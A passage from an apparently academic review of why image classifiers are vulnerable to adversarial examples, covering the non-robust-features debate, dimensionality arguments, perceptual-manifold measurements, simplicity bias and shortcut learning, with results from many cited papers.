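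### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published a set of replies to the paper, including *Robust Feature Leakage*, in which Goh (2019) asked whether the new network could have learned from visible features. When the targets are random, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push towards the target creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that are provably robust. After training on the random-target data, it reached 23.5% on the real test images, so robust features can account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule data, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result is the stronger evidence.

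Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not contain useful features. Alongside the network $f$ under attack, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design, each from a different random start. He then looked for a small change that makes $f$ answer with the target class $t$ while the other networks go on answering with the true class $y$, by minimising

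$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big].$$

This makes the search favour weaknesses peculiar to $f$ over patterns that all the networks use. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. For the results in the table, each colour value could change by up to 8 of 255 steps.

| Method of attack | Success against $f$ | Success against a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the examples, correct labels | Accuracy after training on the examples, shifted labels |
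|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fool $f$ almost every time but almost never fool another network. A network trained on them learns to call cats "deer", as a person would, and learns almost nothing about the correct labels. So some adversarial examples contain no predictive patterns, although the standard attack usually finds ones that do. A network trained on examples from Nakkiran's standard attack also learned more about the shifted labels than about the correct ones. When he limited the straight-line length of the change instead, the new network matched the correct labels more often (33.2%) than the shifted ones (27.3%).

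He also built a dataset that should have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 could then fool it on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it memorised the wrong labels. Those labels are part of the data, so the data do contribute to the fragility, but it does not come from any predictive pattern in the images.

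Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said their claim was that fixing a network's bugs will not make it robust as long as it keeps using useful, non-robust features. They had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which fits the link they had proposed between transfer and useful features.

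Nakkiran's objection is harder to answer. He considers the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, we can define a second function that has the same value on every natural image but the opposite value on nearly identical images that never occur naturally. This function predicts the label equally well, but a tiny change to the image reverses its value. The definition therefore can't distinguish a dataset that makes networks fragile from one that doesn't, unless we also specify which functions a network can learn. The fixed-rule experiment partly avoids this problem by using patterns that networks do learn, but its results then depend on the networks as well as the data.

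### The same images under other kinds of training

If non-robust features are simply facts about the images, we might expect them to help any method that learns from images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using three kinds of training that, unlike supervised training, do not use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar representations to different versions of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

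Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, largely following the 2019 procedure, and trained networks on them with each of the four methods. They then fitted a linear readout to each representation and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained on the original images with the same method. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust images. Non-robust features worked well under supervised training but poorly under the other three methods.

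The effect of an attack also depends on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. For a classifier built on a contrastive network, an attack on the contrastive objective lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The separation isn't absolute, since accuracy fell to 33.2% after Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed the changed image's representation away from the original's.

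The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the images alone do not determine which patterns a network will encode. It does not establish their further conclusion, that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training rather than real features. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and a pattern can correlate with the label whether or not a particular method learns it. Contrastive training does not use the labels, so it rewards a network less for encoding a faint pattern whose main value is to predict them.

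Each training method also has its own fragile patterns. Li and colleagues made a non-robust dataset by attacking a contrastive network. Contrastive training on this dataset gave 60.0% accuracy, while supervised training gave only 18.7%.

They also used a stricter test, AutoAttack, to evaluate the images rebuilt with adversarially trained networks. A supervised network trained on these images reached a robust accuracy of about 19% against changes of length 0.5, not far below the 21.85% from 2019. Its robust accuracy was about 12% when the attack could change every colour value by up to 4 of 255 steps. Networks trained without labels did worse, with robust accuracies in one comparison of 0.2% for contrastive learning and 2.7% for masked image modelling. Without the usual random flips and crops of the training images, the supervised network's robust accuracy against changes of length 0.5 was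 only 8.2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

### A trained network selected the patterns

Both of the 2019 experiments use a trained network to make the new dataset. The rebuilt images copy what an adversarially trained network represents, and the images with wrong-looking labels contain whatever patterns change an ordinary network's output. Learned representations therefore influence the datasets in experiments that are supposed to test the data alone.

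In the Distill discussion, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network may be learning to imitate the old one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures. They agreed that it learns the old network's features, which was also their hypothesis. Copying those features would not help on the test set unless they also predicted labels in real photographs.

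This answers the charge that the result is an artefact, but the old network still played an important role by selecting certain predictive patterns from all those in the images. The experiment doesn't show whether another learner would have selected the same ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in superposition instead.

Evidence that does not depend on a trained network to construct the patterns would strengthen the case that the training data explain the mistakes. In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency components alone, the fine variations between neighbouring pixels. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of networks learning from data that look meaningless to people.

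Research on backdoors also suggests that the training data contributes to these mistakes. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small patch, that an attacker plants in the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the patch appears. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that ordinary datasets can contain natural triggers. For example, an attacker can make a network trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball" by adding a small pattern to a picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used 100 images to construct such patterns for three networks and found that they also worked on other networks trained on the same dataset. The paper identifies the dataset as an important root cause, although it too used trained networks to find the patterns.

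In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to remove links that could be due to chance. They used the statistics of the images and labels to find these patterns, without optimising an attack against any network. When they added the patterns to images, the networks' predictions changed in the expected direction. The patterns had more specific effects than general damage to the image, such as noise, and they worked across different architectures.

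This greatly weakens the distillation objection, since no trained network was needed to select the patterns. It supports the view that some weaknesses come from the dataset and appear in any standard network trained on it. However, a pattern that shifts a network's predictions is not necessarily an adversarial example, because it may be visible or leave the top answer unchanged. Transfer across architectures also doesn't show whether networks trained with a different objective would respond the same way, and the results of Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would.

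### Why networks use these patterns and people do not

The adversarially trained network in the first 2019 experiment learned from the same photographs as the ordinary one. Adversarial training alters these photographs but does not add new ones. At the larger attack size, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 70.90%, while the ordinary network's was zero. So the photographs contain enough information to train a fairly robust classifier, but ordinary training does not produce one.

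Networks may learn non-robust features partly because these features increase accuracy. The adversarially trained network was 4.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. But accuracy can't be the only reason. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training on it produces a classifier that is accurate but not robust. Part of the reason may be simplicity bias, the tendency of training to rely on the simplest predictive feature.

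Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. The loss does not include that judgement unless researchers add it, for example through adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers two reasons why people might miss patterns that predict so well. Their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. People may still detect some of these patterns, though. The same paper cites an experiment in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, and they did so well above chance for most of the images.

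## Would any classifier with so many inputs be easy to fool?

Explanations based on the training data depend on patterns in the images that a network could have learned. Another explanation is based only on the number of inputs. As in the earlier example of a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. If this were enough, any classifier with so many inputs would be easy to fool, whatever it had learned.

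### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a classifier that has no hidden layers and computes a single weighted sum, $w \cdot x$. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging attack moves every value by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score shifts by

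$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each input has a weight of size 0.01 and can change by at most 8/255, the usual limit, the worst change shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the sign of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The worst change therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs.

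Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method changes the input in a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and let each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. A network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with error rates under attack of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

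"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This classifier applies its weights directly to the pixels, so it has no internal representation that could have caused the errors.

### The same number of inputs, with and without the weakness

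A shift of 0.96 can reverse the answer only if ordinary scores are about that small, but scores can also grow with the number of inputs. If an image's values average 0.2 in the direction of the weights, its score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 6.1, which is too large for the attack to reverse.

A simple rule could call an image "bright" if its average value is above the midpoint between black and white, and "dark" otherwise. Images of random noise with 3,072 values almost always have an average very close to the midpoint, so changing every value by one or two of the 255 brightness steps is usually enough to reverse the rule's answer. Reversing it on Nakkiran's all-black and all-white images takes much larger changes, even though the rule and the number of inputs are the same, because those images lie much farther from the boundary between the classes.

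Some theorems apply to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, describe results by Fawzi and colleagues for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube. Any division of such a space into a few sizeable classes leaves most points close to a point in another class. Shafahi and colleagues extended this to images from certain generative models. These results depend on how the inputs are distributed, and real photographs do not fill the space evenly. Daniely and Schacham argue that the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists, since adversarial examples are puzzling only because people are not fooled by them. Networks with the same 3,072 inputs range from zero to about 74% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

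Goodfellow and colleagues also did not think that having many inputs was enough to make a classifier easy to fool. They tested a radial basis function network, which is confident only near stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that could resist the attack had high error even on their training images. They therefore suggested that ease of training conflicts with robustness, because nearly linear networks are easier to train but robustness requires nonlinearity. On this account, the weakness comes from the kind of function that researchers choose to train.

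*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that networks are linear enough for this argument. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but the path between the two images can cross many regions while the network's slope changes only a little. Salvatore and colleagues also point out that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, which suggests that curvature matters too.

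### Networks that have learned nothing

A random linear function shows why training is unnecessary for adversarial examples. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given input, so the score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ is typically only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shortest change that reverses its sign has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

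For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 1.8% of the image's length as a vector. Several theorems extend the result to networks with hidden layers and random weights drawn from a bell curve. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covers two layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers any fixed number of layers.

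| Theorem | Random network | Restriction on layer widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed number of layers | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth activations | Not exponentially wide; with ReLU, also wider than the input | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed number of layers | Widest layer not exponentially wider than the narrowest | One gradient step |

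A change of length $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, reverses the decision with high probability, as in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem for convolutional networks. Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attack needs, so the network is almost linear there. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to more activation functions.

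Since these networks are untrained, learned representations cannot be necessary for adversarial examples. However, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues describes a limit that no real network comes close to. Its proof assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than a very large power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The bound on the size of the change to the input also grows exponentially with the number of layers.

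Bartlett and colleagues also prove that this weakness can disappear in random networks that are deep enough. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the number of inputs, the network can compute an almost constant function, and no small change to the input reverses its answer. Having many inputs therefore doesn't make every random network easy to fool, although a network that gives nearly every image the same answer is useless as a classifier.

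The theorems do not show what makes trained networks fragile. A random network gives an image a small score because its weights are unrelated to the image, but training adjusts the weights to give the right class a high score. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and fail for the same reason. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones. The images had length 28, with $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1, and for most of them a change a few units long was enough to change the network's answer. This roughly agrees with the theorem, but it would also be expected if the attack reversed patterns that the networks had learned.

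Learning plays a larger role in why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. When their deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network agreed in only 54.3% of such cases. Having many inputs could make each classifier easy to fool, but agreement on the wrong class depends on the similar weights they learned from the data.

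### The images that a network confidently calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues accept that dimension is the culprit, but they mean a dimension that differs between networks even when the number of inputs is the same. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

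Here $D$ is the number of input values, $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's confidence, and the threshold $p_0$ is usually 0.9. The corresponding human set contains the images that people would confidently call cats, and the researchers represent it with photographs of cats.

To sample the network's set, they start with an image of pure noise, with each value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image a little in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the class, and move any value that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest end. They stop when the confidence exceeds the threshold. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a version with a single gradient step, which made their network assign noise to the chosen CIFAR-10 class 75.3% of the time on average.

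The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If one has a variance of 1 and the other 0.1, the ratio is about 1.2. If samples vary equally in all directions, the ratio equals the number of dimensions.

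| Network | Input values | Ratio for the network's samples | Ratio for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

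A different estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the network's cat region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it.

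CLIP learned to match images with captions, so the researchers could replace the class with any text. They required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, although natural images score only about 0.3 on simple prompts and noise scores about 0.25. The string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave samples of essentially the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise, so the high dimension does not depend on the prompt having a meaning.

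Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension, although the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The relation is loose in places. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples were unrecognisable. Another, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and people could recognise these animals in its samples. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same negative relation.

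Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the noise had to move. The squared straight-line distance was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and close to zero for those with the highest. For comparison, the squared distance between two random noise images of this size averages 512.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise?

Images of pure noise vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so their true participation ratio is 3,072. Chance variation in a million samples lowers the estimate to about 3,063. The samples from the ordinary network gave almost the same value, about 3,060. For images with 150,528 values, a million samples of pure noise would give about 131,000, and the ordinary ImageNet network gave over 130,000.

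An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to the starting noise to become confident, so the samples have nearly the same dimension as that noise. If the researchers had started from photographs, equally tiny changes would have produced samples that still looked like photographs, with a participation ratio probably close to 10. The ratio therefore depends on the starting images as well as the network.

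In the strict mathematical sense, the perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network that has one, including the most robust. A network's confidence changes continuously with the input, so an image above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction within the allowed range. The manifold's size and shape differ between networks.

The appendices contain only a partial control for the starting point. For the class "truck", Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images of other classes. The distances from these images were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two closely tracked each other across networks, but the paper does not give the dimension of these samples. The gibberish prompt doesn't settle the matter either, because its samples also started from noise. If the noise largely determined the dimension, we would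 expect every prompt to give a similar result.

The low dimensions of the robust networks cannot simply come from the noise, because their samples moved far from it and sometimes became recognisable animals. But part of the difference may come from the threshold. Robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical cat photographs from a robust network's cat region but includes them in an ordinary network's. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

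*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, started from a training image of another class instead of noise. The image could change only within a random slice of the input space. The researchers increased the number of dimensions in the slice until they could reliably find an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50% confidence. The fewer dimensions they needed, the higher the effective dimension of the class region. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 were enough for every class, so each region had an effective dimension above 3,000. The high dimension of these regions is therefore not just an artefact of starting from noise.

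However, Fort and colleagues found that networks whose class regions had higher dimensions were more robust to random noise and to the distortions in a standard test set, such as blur. More training data and wider layers also went with higher dimensions, while training on random labels lowered them. These networks were not adversarially trained or tested against worst-case attacks, so the two results can both be true. But together they make it unlikely that a lower dimension improves every kind of robustness.

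Fort and colleagues also give a participation ratio of about 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, instead of 10. With that value, the most robust networks would already match natural images. But the figure of 260 must be an error or rest on a different definition, because they report in the same paper that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. Under the formula above, this limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9² ≈ 121.

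### Does a high dimension make a network fragile?

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the class region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second measures how far the image lies beyond its edge in the remaining directions. In their simulation with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

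This fall depends on the radii as well as the dimension. The simulation used radii between 6 and 30, chosen so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid had roughly the estimated volume of the ordinary network's region. For a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468, compared with about 509 for a 20-dimensional region of the same radius. A small region can therefore be far from most images whatever its dimension. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 is much too large to explain adversarial examples, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3.

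The bright-or-dark rule shows that a classifier can have a high measured dimension without being fragile. Suppose the rule is 90% confident as soon as the average brightness is slightly above or below the midpoint. Samples that start from noise would hardly need to move, so their participation ratio would be about 3,060, as for the ordinary network. But the rule would still be robust on all-black and all-white images. The check on trucks is the evidence that, for real networks and photographs, closeness to noise goes with closeness to natural images.

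The correlation across the 18 networks may therefore mostly reflect their fragility. Robust accuracy depends on how small a change to a photograph can alter the network's answer, and the dimension of the network's samples depends on how small a change to noise can do so. Near-linearity could make small changes enough in both cases, giving the network low robust accuracy and samples that keep the high dimension of the noise.

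To test whether dimension is a cause, researchers would have to change it directly. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce it, but none of the networks they compared was trained for that purpose. Researchers could add a penalty on the dimension to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and measure robust accuracy. If the dimension fell and robust accuracy did not rise, the low dimension of today's robust networks would look like a by-product of adversarial training.

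## Why does training prefer some predictive features to others?

The training data and the number of inputs only partly determine which features a network uses. If shape and background both predict whether a picture shows a cow or a camel, a network could use either or both. The training algorithm determines which it uses, and consistently favours some features over others. The best-known example is simplicity bias, which favours the simplest predictive feature.

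### One simple feature against 49 complex ones

To study this bias, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure how complex each feature was. Each example has 50 features, any one of which determines the label. The first feature is simple, with values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are more complex. The values of each fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four thresholds.

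To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features across the test examples. This broke the link between those features and the label but left the others intact. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature lowered this measure to 0.50. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.00, as did shuffling 249 in a larger version. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was missing.

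Whether a feature counts as simple depends on the other features available. When the simplest feature had five bands and the others had seven, the networks used only the one with five. Four standard image classifiers also used only the simpler feature when trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. The classifiers relied on the digits alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

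Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks still ignored the complex features and reached about 95% accuracy on test examples. Most of them fitted over 99% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the labels that the simple feature couldn't predict instead of learning a complex feature.

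### Why a small margin follows

The margin of a classifier is the smallest distance from any example to the boundary between the classes. If a network uses only one feature, its margin can be no larger than the margin that feature provides.

Suppose a simple feature $x_1$ is at least 0.1 for cows and at most −0.1 for camels. A complex feature $x_2$ is either −2 or 2 for cows and 0 for camels. A network that uses only the simple feature answers "cow" when $x_1 > 0$. For a cow with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, lowering $x_1$ by just over 0.1 changes the answer to "camel". A network that used only the complex feature could answer "cow" when $|x_2| > 1$. The same cow is 1 away from that threshold, ten times as far as it is from the threshold on $x_1$, but a network that ignores $x_2$ doesn't benefit from the larger margin.

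With 49 complex features of this kind, a classifier could use the score

$$\sum_{i=2}^{50} \big(|x_i| - 1\big),$$

which is 49 for every cow and −49 for every camel. The shortest change that brings it to zero moves all 49 features by 1, and its length is $\sqrt{49} = 7$. The margin of such a classifier grows with the square root of the number of features it uses, while the margin of the simple rule stays at 0.1.

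Shah and colleagues confirmed that their networks had this weakness. They searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most inputs, and 99.6% of the change they found fell on the simple feature. Networks with different architectures were vulnerable to changes in essentially the same direction, which suggests another reason why adversarial examples transfer. The simple feature is also non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

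Adversarial training on these datasets made the networks somewhat more robust but did not remove the bias. The networks still ignored every complex feature and were less robust than they could have been.

For a simplified dataset, Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces this result in a network with one hidden layer. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the complex one by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values, so the hidden layer barely responds to that feature. Here the bias affects the representation itself.

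Spurious cues such as backgrounds may be simple in this sense, but that is a hypothesis, because nobody can count the thresholds that separate cows from camels in real photographs. Real features also tend to be imperfect and correlated with each other, which may make the preference for simple features less extreme than in these experiments.

### Features that predict well and features that are easy to extract

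Number of thresholds is only one way in which a feature can be easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$, and combined them into an input with 100 values:

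$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s .$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_s$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

The statistically best classifier also gives some weight to the shortcut, because the two features are correlated and both carry information. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than this classifier did. In one setting, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on the shortcut too much by this measure, and the excess was larger in deeper networks. A large enough difference in availability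 could make a network prefer the less predictive feature.

Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle four times as large. A ResNet-18, a small version of a common image classifier, relied too much on the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more predictive. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

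In tests on Waterbirds, networks relied more on the background than its predictivity justified. Accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings rose when the researchers made the background smaller, removed patches of it or took away its colour. These experiments changed the background's availability directly, so they are better evidence that availability affects what networks use than a correlation between size and use would be.

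Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes training through a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With a linear hidden layer, the network has no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU activations, it is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature whenever

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c ,$$

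where $\mu$ is the distance of a feature's class average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. According to the formula, the shortcut needs to be only about 24% stronger in the input to become the preferred feature.

The formula predicts which feature the network prefers, but not how strongly. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity that measures sensitivity, so the effect could be very small. For real datasets, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability by how closely a feature aligns with the patterns that a network should learn fastest under the same kernel theory.

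### A cue in three images out of 50,000

A cue can be so easy to learn that a handful of examples is enough. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern, such as a small square or a fixed field of random noise, to a few training images of one class. Each of their three datasets had 50,000 or 60,000 training images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the probability the network gave that class by more than 10 percentage points.

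For the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked training images were enough to increase this count significantly on all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Noise spread over the whole image was generally easier to learn than a small square in a corner, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about size.

A network can learn a cue that appears in only three of 50,000 training images. The cue doesn't help predict the labels of the other 49,997, so predictivity across the whole dataset can't explain why the network learns it. But the cue is always right when it appears, and it is strong and easy to separate from the rest of the image. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found that the effect of a strong cue rises sharply as soon as the share of examples containing it is above zero.

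They also tested natural cues in 55,838 training photographs, each labelled with an object and a context, such as autumn or water. They removed every photograph with a particular context, then put back a few that showed one kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make a network significantly more likely to predict that object whenever the context appeared. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so the effect can occur without training from scratch.

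The strongest noise patterns somewhat lowered accuracy in networks never trained on them, so learning did not cause all of the damage. Penalising large weights or adding random noise to the training images weakened the learned link, but neither removed it.

### Failure when the right feature is simple and perfect

Training can make a model rely on a spurious cue even when the true feature is simple and perfectly reliable, so the true feature's complexity or unreliability can't be the only reason this happens. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this in tasks where a linear classifier can predict every label from the true feature, while the spurious cue is sometimes wrong.

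The smallest such task has a shape feature that equals 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a background feature that equals the shape feature in a fraction $p$ of the training images. The linear classifier with the largest margin gives the background feature zero weight, whatever the value of $p$. Linear classifiers trained on real images still use cues like the background, and Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons.

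They call the first a geometric skew. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier needed larger weights to separate a larger training set by a fixed margin, perhaps because larger sets contain more examples that are hard to separate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures have the usual background. A classifier that uses only shape must separate all 1,000 by shape. If it also uses the background, that helps separate the 950, so its shape weights mainly have to separate the 50 exceptions, which is easier because there are fewer of them. Using both features therefore takes smaller weights overall. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights for a fixed margin on the training data, so it uses the background as well as shape.

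Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions using shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the pictures. If the background is always 1 or −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

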